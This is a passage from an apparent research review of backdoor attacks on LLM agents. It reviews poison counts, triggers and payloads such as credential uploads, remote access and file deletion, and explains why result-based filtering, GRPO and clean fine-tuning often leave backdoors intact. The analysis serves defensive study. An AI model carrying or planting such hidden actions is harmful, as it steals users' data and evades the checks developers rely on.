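The ASR is convincing, but the false-trigger rate comes from an easy test. Zhang and Pei measured it on 5,000 general requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, few of which concern streaming software or dementia. A harder test would use requests from the same field that contain only one of the two trigger words, because those would show whether the agent learned the combination or just the topic. Yang and colleagues' shopping agent made mistakes on near misses of this kind, which were requests for other shoes. *SilentCall* used a much stricter comparison, between requests that differed only in the year.

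Zhang and Pei also measured response quality only while the backdoor was inactive. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, the poisoned models scored 0.9% lower than the originals. Each poisoned training example ends in a helpful response, so the triggered answers may well have been good, but Zhang and Pei report no score for them. Their experiment shows that ordinary words can reliably set off a hidden call, but it adds little to the evidence that the user still gets a correct answer.

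### How many poisoned examples it takes

Zhang and Pei used 125,000 poisoned examples for each field and didn't try to find the minimum needed. That minimum matters mainly to an outsider who can slip only a few examples into someone else's dataset, because a publisher can make as many as it likes.

Boisvert and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate on τ-Bench jumped once there were enough poisoned examples. With 40 poisoned examples alongside about 4,000 clean ones, the 7-billion-parameter agent never made the hidden call. With 80, it made the call in 1.0% of triggered tasks, and with 100, in 97.1%. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect.

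Pallakonda and colleagues looked more systematically for the minimum number of poisoned examples, in the 161 training runs mentioned earlier, all on the 4-billion-parameter model. They varied the number of poisoned examples, N, from 25 to 3,181, and the number of benign ones, B, from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR reached 90%, which happened in 63 runs, all with at least 750 poisoned examples. Installation was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples upward, but never certain. In four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in their random seed, the ASR was 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The final training loss was almost the same in all four, so a developer could not tell from it which backdoors had installed.

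Their best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data is that attacks with 750 examples could fail even when those examples made up 49% of the data, while many runs with a share of around 30% succeeded. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found the same for chat models that learn to comply with harmful requests. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, adding more clean data barely changed the attack success rate.

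But Pallakonda and colleagues overstate it when they say that grouping the runs by share gives no steady trend. From the lowest share to the highest, the backdoor installed in 0%, 7%, 46%, 35%, 48%, 85% and 100% of runs. That is a clear rise with one dip, which is based on 17 runs. The number of poisoned examples clearly matters, but these runs don't rule out that the share matters too.

The benign examples instead keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 had a rate that low. With just 795 benign examples, the median false-trigger rate was 94%.

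Simple frequency copying would put the boundary in about the same place. A model that ignored the date would give the hidden call a probability of roughly N/(N + B), so with greedy decoding it would make the call on every request if N were larger than B, and on none if N were smaller. Many of the "installed" backdoors with more poisoned than benign examples may therefore make the hidden call in any year, much as the translation agent uses the same tool for any text. They would then not be backdoors in the usual sense.

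The minimum of 750 poisoned examples is best understood as the number this model needed to learn the date condition. The smallest benign set had 795 examples, so poisoned examples were in the minority in every run below 750, and a model that copied frequencies would never have made the hidden call. The model could reach a high ASR only by learning what the date meant.

Developers can't rely on clean data to stop a backdoor from being installed, and adding it can make a backdoor that does get installed harder to notice. The second effect may be weaker with ordinary clean data, because the benign examples in *SilentCall* were unusually well suited to teaching the model when not to make the hidden call. They came from the same conversations as the poisoned examples, but with an earlier date and no hidden call.

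The minimums in the two studies are about a factor of ten apart.

| Experiment | Model size | Trigger | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | 7 billion | a privacy notice in a customer's record | 80 | 100 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | 7–8 billion | a hidden passage on a web page | fewer than 225 | 454 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | the year in the system date | fewer than 750 | often 1,000, sometimes over 2,000 |

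Model size probably accounts for part of the difference. With 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench, the ASR was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and almost 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pretraining, where the ASR for their more successful trigger rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Larger models seem to learn rare associations more easily, so the figures from *SilentCall* may be too high for the models people now use as agents.

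How the models were trained also matters. Boisvert and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, while Pallakonda and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. When Li and colleagues tried to reproduce *BadAgent* on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, they could not plant the backdoor with adapters and had to train all the weights. The original *BadAgent* experiments succeeded with adapters on models of 6 billion parameters and more, so using adapters may make a backdoor harder to plant mainly in small models.

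The trigger could matter most. The privacy notice is a long, distinctive passage that appears in no clean example, and the hidden call comes right after it. The date is a few characters at the start of a conversation, and every clean example has one too, with only the value differing. On WebArena, with poison in 5% of the data (more than 2,000 examples), Boisvert and colleagues got an ASR of 98.2% with a natural passage as the trigger and 8.4% with a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. A number like "100 examples" therefore applies to one trigger in one setting. Even there it may be partly luck, because Boisvert and colleagues give a single figure at each count near the jump, and the four runs in *SilentCall* show that two models trained on the same data can differ widely.

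These minimums also apply only to fine-tuning on poisoned examples. The poisoned 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' pretraining corpus came to about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) directly edited seven neurons of an 8-billion-parameter agent, using just 23 trajectories to fit the changes. The agent then produced the planted command in 98.8% of triggered tests.

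## Which corrupted paths leave the result intact

An action that an attacker plants in an agent's trajectory leaves the user's result intact only if it doesn't destroy, replace or use up anything the task still needs. The hidden upload in the web server example meets this condition. Deleting the log would destroy something the task needs, showing the agent a different log would replace it, and making a hundred useless calls could use up the agent's steps.

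Even when the condition is met, the agent can reach a correct result only if it continues the task after the malicious step. Whether it does depends largely on what follows that step in the poisoned examples.

| Corruption | What the agent does | When the result survives |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | uses the attacker's option instead of another | when the options are interchangeable for the user's purpose |
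| Addition | makes an extra call beside the ones the task needs | when the call leaves the task's files, pages and information alone |
| Detour | leaves the route to the answer and goes somewhere else | when the agent comes back with enough steps left |
| Truncation | takes an action that ends the task | it doesn't |

To test a corruption against the condition, one needs to know how many of the *corrupted* runs still end correctly. Call that share c₁, and let c₀ be the share of correct endings among triggered runs in which the planted behaviour did not appear. If A is the attack success rate, the task success rate on triggered tasks is

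S = A × c₁ + (1 − A) × c₀

S is nearly the same as c₁ when A is close to 100%. At lower A, S can be fairly high just because the backdoor often failed to fire.

### Substituting what the user receives

In the Translate_v3 experiment, swapping one translation service for another left the pass rate about the same. In the sneaker experiments of Yang and colleagues, run in a simulated shop called WebShop, the backdoor changes what the user gets. The Query-Attack agent searches only for Adidas, the attacker's brand, and the Observation-Attack agent buys Adidas if it appears in the search results.

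For each attack, they scored the agents on 100 sneaker requests, using the pass rate and a reward, given here out of 100, that measures how well the purchase fits the request. The best comparison is with a matched clean agent, trained on 50 extra harmless trajectories for the same requests that the attacker poisoned. The two attacks used different test requests, so the figures are comparable only within each pair of rows.

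| Agent | ASR | Pass rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack requests, matched clean agent | 0% | 84% | 61.8 |
| Query-Attack requests, 50 poisoned examples | 100% | 94% | 48.3 |
| Observation-Attack requests, matched clean agent | 7% | 86% | 54.8 |
| Observation-Attack requests, 50 poisoned examples | 78% | 89% | 40.0 |

The backdoored agents have a slightly higher pass rate than the clean ones, but their reward is 13 to 15 points lower. Whether the corrupted path leaves the result "correct" therefore depends on whether the tester scores completion or quality. If a user asks for black sneakers in size 10 and gets some other Adidas shoe, for example, the order is complete but the result is poor.

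Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the lower reward. If the Adidas sneakers on offer don't match the requested colour or size, the agent may click back and forth until it runs out of rounds. An agent that considers only one brand will also often miss a better match from another. The second reason probably matters more here, because the backdoored agents finished more of their tasks than the clean ones did. If an unfinished task scores zero, the average reward per completed task fell from about 74 to 51 under Query-Attack and from about 64 to 45 under Observation-Attack.

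The size of the loss is uncertain. With 40 poisoned examples instead of 50, Query-Attack also had an ASR of 100%, but the reward was 56.5, only 5 points below the matched clean agent. It is much clearer that the attacks lower the reward. Yang and colleagues trained twelve backdoored agents for these two attacks, using 5 to 50 poisoned examples, and eleven had a lower reward than their matched clean agent.

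The Observation-Attack figures probably also overstate the harm to an average shopper. Yang and colleagues picked test requests for which Adidas sneakers appeared in the search results but a clean agent would not choose them. A preference for Adidas nearly always changes the purchase on those requests, but Adidas would sometimes have been the best buy anyway across all requests.

A further test used a wider trigger that included other goods that Adidas sells, such as shirts and boots. The Query-Attack agent's reward was 37.0, compared with 43.3 for its matched clean agent, and its pass rate was 80%, compared with 82%. The loss is smaller, but the attack success rate is also lower, at 68%. The paper reports exactly the same reward and pass rate for the Observation-Attack agent, which may be a copying error, so this test adds only a little evidence.

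The loss appears only when the trigger is present. On 200 shopping requests that didn't involve sneakers, the agents with 50 poisoned examples scored 60.8 and 65.1, while the matched clean agents scored 61.7 and 62.3.

These experiments also limit what the translation result shows, because it rests on the pass rate, which did not reflect the loss in the shop. The pass rate shows that the agents finished the translations, but not that the translations were as good as a rival service's. Nobody measured the loss in quality, though it may well be small, because translation services are more interchangeable than shoes.

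An attacker who profits from the path, such as the owner of a shopping site, doesn't need to change which product the agent buys, as in the example where it buys the same Pumas from a different site. If the attacker instead profits from sales of a particular product, the backdoor has to change the purchase whenever another product fits the user's request better.

### Steering several steps in a row

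An attacker may need to alter more than one step to reach their goal. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that controls three steps in WebShop and leads the agent to the most expensive item. The agent abandons the user's request and buys something else, so the result is not intact, but this attack is still the clearest evidence that a backdoor can steer an agent through several steps.

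The backdoor needs a sequence of triggers. The first, tr₁, is a rare token in the user's request. Each later one is a piece of text from a page on the way to the target item. The agent takes the k-th malicious action only if it sees tr_k after seeing tr₁, …, tr_k−1 in order. Each malicious action opens the page that contains the next trigger, so seeing that trigger indicates that the earlier steps went to plan. If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent takes a *rollback* action, which interrupts the malicious sequence and returns the agent to ordinary behaviour.

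In four text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded at each step in 95% to 100% of cases. When only part of the sequence was present, the agents took a malicious action in at most 4% of cases. For Llama 3.1, the three steps succeeded in 99%, 98% and 95% of cases. Qiu and colleagues report the average, 97%, but if each figure counts only runs in which the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of completing all three is about 92%. For a model that also reads images, they report a success rate at the third step of 100% in the summary but 75% in the step-by-step breakdown.

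Qiu and colleagues also found that the backdoor can make an agent better at its ordinary work, which they attribute to the varied and interrupted trajectories in the poisoned data. One model, AgentLM-7B, completed 38% of shopping tasks before any further training, 56% after training on clean trajectories, and 68% after training with the backdoor. Of the other three models, one did only two points better with the backdoor than with clean training, and two did worse (3% against 6%, and 10% against 18%). All these figures come from tasks without the trigger sequence, so they don't show whether a user gets the right product once the backdoor is active.

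The mechanism does not require the last step to be a bad purchase. In other versions, Qiu and colleagues steered the agent towards items priced between $40 and $80, or towards one brand. A user who wanted such an item could be satisfied. The researchers did not score how well purchases matched requests in those versions, so whether multi-step steering can coexist with a good result remains untested.

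### Detours without a return

In one variant of their web experiment, Boisvert and colleagues replaced the hidden call with a jump to a website that the attacker controls. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with poison in 5% of its data, made the jump in 69% of triggered tasks and had a task success rate of 5%. At the same poisoning ratio, agents that leaked data without navigating away completed 14.1% or 16.0% of tasks, depending on trigger length. All these rates are low because the benchmark is hard for a model of this size. Before any training, the model completed 0.6% of tasks.

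The formula above suggests that almost none of the redirected runs ended correctly. The agent stayed on course in 31% of tasks. If it completed about 15% of those, as the data-leaking agents did, they contribute 0.31 × 15, or 4.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the 5% completion rate. The estimate assumes that the agent was equally likely to jump on easy and hard tasks, but even a fairly large imbalance would leave c₁ very low.

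Boisvert and colleagues explain that redirection takes the agent outside the scope of its task. The way they built their poisoned web examples suggests a more specific reason, since each example pairs one page with one action. After a hidden call, the browser still shows the page the agent was working on, and the agent's clean training covers what to do there. A redirect instead leaves the agent on the attacker's page, which its clean training does not cover. The original site still exists and the agent has an action for going back, but it didn't return to the task.

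They also connect the lower ASR (69%, compared with 91% to 98% for leaking data) to the poor fit between the jump and the task. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one model and one malicious action.

### Searches that keep returning the same document

Corrupting the evidence an agent reads is more likely to spoil the result than adding a call, because the agent bases its answer on that evidence. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) measured the damage from a backdoor in the *retriever*, the model that picks documents from a collection in response to a search query. The attack left the agent and the documents unchanged.

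In the notation used earlier, the agent's policy π_θ is clean, and the attacker has changed the environment O, which turns a search into an observation. The agent writes sensible queries but gets bad results. Thought-Attack trains the agent to give the right answer after a corrupted path. An attacker who supplies only the retriever lacks this advantage and has no control over how the agent responds to what it reads.

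The trigger is an ordinary English word in the user's question. At each round, the retriever receives the original question together with the agent's latest query, so the trigger stays present however the agent rewords its search. In the targeted version of the attack, the trigger makes the retriever return one existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question. Xu and colleagues tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from several documents, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

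| Questions and retriever | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger | Searches per question, no trigger | Searches per question, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.6 | 26.5 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 71.2 | 48.7 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.5 | 46.3 | 1.61 | 2.56 |

With the trigger present, the cathedral article was among the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of questions. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched about one more time per question, probably because the cathedral article didn't answer what it had asked. The extra searches didn't help because they returned the same article.

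One irrelevant document in three might not do this much damage on its own. A retriever of this kind represents the query and each document as a list of numbers and returns the documents closest to the query. Training that pulls triggered queries towards the cathedral article probably also pulls them towards similar articles, so the other two results would get worse too. Xu and colleagues don't report what those results were.

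A corrupted search leaves the result intact mainly when the agent didn't need that search. To explain why some answers survived, Xu and colleagues note that an agent can ignore an irrelevant document, find the evidence in a later round, or answer from what it learned in training. The smaller loss on TriviaQA fits the last explanation, because a model is more likely to know a single well-known fact than the whole chain of facts behind a HotpotQA question.

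In another attack by Xu and colleagues, the retriever favours documents that tend to keep the agent searching. In its strongest form, the number of searches rose by 78% to 88% and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. No search reached the limit of 100 rounds per question, so the agents did not fail because they ran out of rounds, which points to the poor evidence instead. Under a tighter limit, agents can also fail by running out of rounds. In one of the paper's examples of an attack that suppresses useful documents, the agent correctly named Ty Cobb after two searches when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, it searched five times, hit its limit and gave no answer.

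### Acting beside the task or ending it

Syros and colleagues build the compatibility condition into the design of their backdoors for coding agents. They divide payloads, the actions the attacker wants carried out, into two kinds. A *truncating* payload destroys the state the task depends on, so the task cannot continue. Their example deletes the files the agent is working on. An *interleaving* payload runs alongside the task without affecting its outcome. One of their examples leaks the user's later commands to the attacker, and another gives the attacker remote access to the machine.

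The poisoned examples differ in the same way. For a truncating payload, Syros and colleagues end the example shortly after the malicious call and discard the rest of the original trajectory. For an interleaving payload, they keep the rest and train the agent on it, so the agent learns both to make the malicious call and to finish the task.

They tested the backdoors on tasks in five public code repositories that were not in the training data. These are the success rates at the higher of their two poisoning ratios:

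| Payload | Kind | ASR, 4-billion-parameter model | ASR, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the working files | truncating | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| Leaking the user's commands | interleaving | 94.8% | 84.1% |
| Giving remote access | interleaving | 89.7% | 89.0% |

The paper's headline ASR of 96.2% is for the interleaving payload that leaks commands, in the smaller model after a short round of reinforcement learning. But averaged over the two models in the table, the truncating payload succeeded in 89.2% of cases and the interleaving payloads in 89.4%. At the lower poisoning ratio, the truncating payload did slightly better. An action that ruins the task is apparently no harder to plant than one that leaves it intact, which counts against the idea that poor compatibility explains the lower ASR of the web agent's detour. Compatibility mainly affects what happens to the user's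 task after the backdoor is triggered.

A truncating backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears and the user finds the files gone, whereas an interleaving backdoor can fire repeatedly without giving the user a reason to look. But Syros and colleagues did not measure how often the agent finishes the task when an interleaving payload fires. Their ASR measures how often the payload ran and had its intended effect, and they scored the agents' usefulness only on benchmarks without the trigger. An interleaving payload leaves the task intact by definition, and they built their examples that way, but they give no value for c₁.

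Other experiments suggest that an added call usually leaves the task intact but slightly lowers the success rate. In *SilentCall*, the hidden call occasionally replaced the correct one instead of being added to it. Boisvert and colleagues' smaller shop agents show the same shortfall in task success already described for their 7-billion-parameter ones. Across two sizes and three poisoning ratios, all six poisoned agents completed fewer tasks than the clean agent of the same size, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Each gap is close to the margin of error, and the six comparisons share two clean baselines, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

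It is also not entirely clear what those six figures measure. Boisvert and colleagues report task success alongside the ASR, which suggests that the trigger was present, but elsewhere they describe one of the same figures as success on clean tasks. If the trigger was absent, the gaps reflect how the poisoned training changed the agent's general ability, and making the hidden call could reduce task success by more or less than those gaps.

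## Why filtering and training on results keep the backdoor

Developers often use the result of an attempt to decide what an agent should learn from it. They may drop failed attempts before supervised fine-tuning, or reward successful ones during reinforcement learning. Neither method accounts for how the agent reached the result, so a planted action that leaves the result correct passes both.

### What a filter on results lets through

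A common filter keeps only the trajectories that earned full reward. Boisvert and colleagues built their customer-service dataset this way, and Syros and colleagues started from about 2,400 coding tasks that a teacher model had solved correctly. Both teams then added the planted actions to these successful trajectories. If the original ending is left unchanged, the poisoned copy still looks like a success.

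A filter that keeps only completed tasks can even raise the poisoning ratio. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 trajectories, and an attacker supplied 50 of them, all of which complete their tasks. If half of the other 950 fail, the filter leaves 50 poisoned examples among 525, and the ratio rises from 5% to 9.5%. The filter does remove trajectories that failed because of the planted action, which include truncations and most detours, but it keeps substitutions and added calls.

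Boisvert and colleagues also ran poisoned trajectories through a filter that checked more than the result. In their poisoned-environment experiment on WebArena, one model inferred each trajectory's goal, and another scored how well the trajectory made sense given that goal. Only high-scoring trajectories entered the dataset. The 1,242 poisoned examples that got through were enough to plant the backdoor. The paper doesn't report how many the filter rejected, so its catch rate is unknown.

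### How GRPO scores a hidden call

The score by which GRPO makes an attempt's actions more or less probable is called the *advantage*. For attempt g with reward r_g,

A_g = (r_g − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a backdoored agent tries eight times to find out why a web server won't start. It gives the right answer five times, and in three of those five it also uploads the user's passwords. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

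| Attempts | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, hidden call | 3 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Right answer, no hidden call | 2 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Wrong answer, no hidden call | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same number, regardless of which ones produced the answer. The upload therefore gets the same +0.77 as the call that read the server's log.

In this example, the hidden call happened to appear only in successful attempts. If one failed attempt had also contained it, the advantages of the attempts with the call would add up to about +1.03 instead of +2.32. With two such failures, the total would be −0.26, and training would make the call slightly less probable. In general, if n attempts contain the hidden call, their advantages add up to

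n × (their mean reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

GRPO therefore makes the hidden call more likely when attempts that contain it succeed more often than the rest, and less likely when they succeed less often. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this pattern for traits in general, using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes a trait's average level. In a small model trained with GRPO, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, even though the reward never referred to them.

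As in the previous section, c₁ is the share of corrupted runs that end correctly, and c₀ is the same share among triggered runs without the planted behaviour. If the two are equal, a reward for results neither encourages nor discourages the hidden call on average. The added call may make c₁ slightly smaller than c₀, and GRPO would then tend to make the call less frequent, but the training signal would be weak. For example, if c₁ were 35%, c₀ were 42% and half the attempts contained the call, an attempt with the call would have an average advantage of about −0.07, compared with −0.79 for a failed attempt.

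Even that signal disappears when the backdoor is very reliable. If all eight attempts contain the hidden call, GRPO has no attempt without it for comparison. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the updates that make the call more likely roughly cancel those that make it less likely.

### When the trigger never appears in training

A backdoor can also survive reinforcement learning, whatever the reward measures, if the training tasks never contain the trigger. The agent then never makes the hidden call during training, so even a heavy penalty for unexpected uploads would never apply to it.

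Boisvert and colleagues suggest studying process reward models, which score each step instead of only the result. Such a model could give the password upload a low score even when the final result is correct, but only if the upload occurs. If the backdoor sometimes fires without its trigger, penalizing those calls might just teach the agent to make them only when the trigger is present, much as the benign examples in *SilentCall* did.

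The trigger determines which of the two reasons applies. A developer who trains a translation agent on translation tasks activates its planted preference in every attempt. Training then strengthens or weakens that preference depending on how well the favoured tool translates, so a preference for a good service could grow. The trigger in *SilentCall* is a date in 2026, so an agent trained that year with the real date in its prompt would also meet the trigger every time. A secret phrase or an unusual privacy notice would probably never come up in training.

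### What reinforcement learning left in place

Boisvert and colleagues tested this on their 7-billion-parameter shop agent, which had learned from data with 200 poisoned examples. They ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. Syros and colleagues used a shorter round to repair their backdoored coding agents. The coding scores below are average rewards on two benchmarks, one of command-line tasks and one of real software issues.

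| Agent and test | Clean agent | Backdoored agent before RL | Backdoored agent after RL | ASR before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B, shop tasks | 41.7 | 35.4 | 45.3 | 99.7%, 99.6% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4B, command line | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 94.8%, 96.2% |
| Same agent, software issues | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 | as above |
| Syros and colleagues, 9B, command line | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 84.1%, 83.8% |
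| Same agent, software issues | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 | as above |

The shop agent gained about ten percentage points, nearly all in the first pass through the tasks, and the strength of its backdoor barely changed. It ended up ahead of the clean agent, but the comparison isn't fair because the clean agent had no reinforcement learning. A developer who watched only the task success rate would think the training had gone well.

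Boisvert and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives because the reward doesn't penalise a poisoned trajectory that can still complete the task. This argument is sound for GRPO, but their experiment doesn't test it because none of the training tasks contained the trigger. A reward that did penalise the hidden call would probably have produced much the same result. A direct test would include the trigger in some training tasks and compare a reward for results alone with one that also penalises the call.

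The coding results are less uniform than Syros and colleagues suggest when they conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. The smaller agent recovered, and it overtook the clean agent on command-line tasks, but the larger agent's average scores barely changed. The larger agent appears to have recovered only when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. It then scores 57.8 against the clean agent's 51.3 on command-line tasks, and 57.9 against 59.2 on software issues. Excluding those runs helps diagnose the problem, because the poisoned SFT had doubled the larger agent's timeouts on software issues from 46 to 92, but users still don't get a working fix when the agent runs out of time.

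These training runs were also very short, with 12 updates for the smaller agent and 22 for the larger, and the attacker carried them out. They show that an attacker can repair an agent's ability without losing the backdoor, but they are weaker evidence about whether the backdoor would survive much longer training by a developer.

### Clean fine-tuning erases some backdoors and spares others

A developer can also fine-tune a suspect model on clean trajectories. This left the ASR above 90% in the models that Boisvert and colleagues tested. But *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor.

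The researchers tested coding agents with a backdoor triggered by a comment in the code the agent reads. When the comment appears, the agent issues a command that uploads a file of credentials. Acting as a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 successful trajectories, then trained them with GRPO, giving full reward for resolving an issue and partial reward for a patch close to the reference solution. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on 100 partly completed trajectories containing the trigger, and coding ability on 300 software issues.

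| Model size | ASR as released | ASR after clean SFT | ASR after GRPO | Issues resolved at the three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7%, 6.7%, 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3%, 6.7%, 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7%, 5.3%, 4.7% |

Clean SFT did most of the removal, and GRPO left the rest of the backdoor in place. The 7-billion-parameter model is the most informative case because GRPO improved its task performance while its ASR stayed at 20%. The largest model's almost unchanged ASR is weaker evidence because GRPO didn't improve its performance. That model resolved 33.7% of the issues before the backdoor was added and only 6.7% afterwards, so a developer would probably have rejected it.

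In a few tests the backdoor got stronger during GRPO. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six trajectories that could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment with different data, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers do not settle the cause. The training tasks were clean, so the reward can't have favoured the upload directly. Training may have made the agent better at writing commands in general, including the attacker's.

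More clean training lowered the ASR, but how much depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 trajectories lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, a further 3,100 updates on trajectories it had never seen brought the ASR down to 2%. The new trajectories were all failed attempts, which a filter on results would have thrown away. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning could achieve a low ASR, but not that failures are better for removing backdoors, because the comparison run on old data was shorter and Zhan and colleagues didn't try new successful trajectories.

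### Replacing one backdoor with another

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a more deliberate defence. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to behave normally when the known trigger appears. The defender hopes this training will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

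They ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, with triggers such as the user's location or the language of the request, and actions such as deleting a directory or transferring money. Planting the second backdoor had four different effects on the first:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Rerouted: the old trigger now sets off the new action | 19% |
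| Partly preserved | 10% |
| Intact | 15% |

The paper prints the last three figures without a percent sign, but they add up to the remaining 44%, so they are probably percentages and not counts.

Training away the known backdoor then removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5%, including runs where the backdoor had already gone. But a tester who looks only for the original action would miss rerouting, in which the old trigger still sets off something harmful, and would record the defence as a success.

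This setup differs considerably from ordinary clean SFT, since the first stage deliberately teaches the agent to misbehave. But the experiments suggest that later training disturbs a backdoor more when it covers conditions that resemble the trigger. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original backdoor never survived intact. However, triggers of the same type also shared a phrase that the agent wrote on noticing them, and that phrase may explain much of the disruption.

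### Poison from pretraining

The pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted also survived clean training. They measured it after each stage, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method they used for tuning on human preferences. These are the ASRs for the 4-billion-parameter agent, averaged over three training runs with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text:

| Trigger and way of counting | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
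|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths, any of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File paths, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Clean SFT made this backdoor much stronger. Hu and colleagues explain that pretraining teaches the model to connect the trigger with the attacker's command, but not the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. SFT teaches it that format, which lets it act on the connection. The later stages changed the backdoor little, although GRPO clearly improved the agent's ordinary command-line skill.

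On a single attempt, the file-path trigger works about half the time on average, though individual runs ranged from 37% to 62% after GRPO. Whether the backdoor survived also depended on how the poison was written. The table shows the more successful of two ways of writing it. With the other, the file-path trigger reached only 3.2% after GRPO, even when success on any of 32 attempts counted.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much less poison. When poison made up 0.0005% of the text, or about 2,500 documents, the final agent produced the attacker's command for 1.4% of triggered prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced it. With twenty times as much poison, the rate was 0.8%. Each rate comes from a single training run, so differences at this level are mostly noise. However, the agents never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which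 suggests that a weak trace of the backdoor had survived.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement about clean SFT may come from how much of it the researchers did. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues trained the model on between 2,000 and 10,000 clean examples, counting repeats, and only 70 distinct examples came from the airline tasks they tested it on. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on about 24,000 clean examples, all coding trajectories like those in the test, and used a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) fifty times higher. The τ-Bench result is therefore weak evidence about whether a thorough clean-up would work.

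Light training explains the WebArena result less well. The clean data in that test came from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed, and the ASR was still 100%. The heavy poisoning mentioned earlier could have made that backdoor harder to remove, and so could its trigger, a long passage of text that clean pages don't contain.

Zhan and colleagues offer a way to think about such differences. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the planted action a high probability after the trigger. One clean update changes it from its old value to roughly

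new L_b ≈ old L_b − η (g_b · g_c),

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and g_c is the gradient of the ordinary training loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it by accident. A backdoor's survival then depends on how strong it is at the start and on how the clean data happens to pull.

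The measurements fit this account. The gradients opposed each other in all three of the original backdoored models. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposition, and it kept the most of its backdoor. However, three models is a small sample, and the formula describes a single update, while training consisted of thousands. Small changes in the data also had large effects. In the earlier version of the experiment, clean SFT left the ASR at 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, instead of 20% and 8%.

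The studies also count success differently. Zhan and colleagues give the agent one chance to issue the command, at one point in a trajectory. Boisvert and colleagues count a success if the agent makes the hidden call at any point in a task, and a web agent may meet the trigger on many pages. If an agent has an independent 20% chance of making the call each time it meets the trigger, and meets it ten times per task, it will make the call at least once in about 89% of tasks. So a backdoor that clean SFT has cut to 20% by Zhan and colleagues' count might still look nearly intact by Boisvert and colleagues' count.

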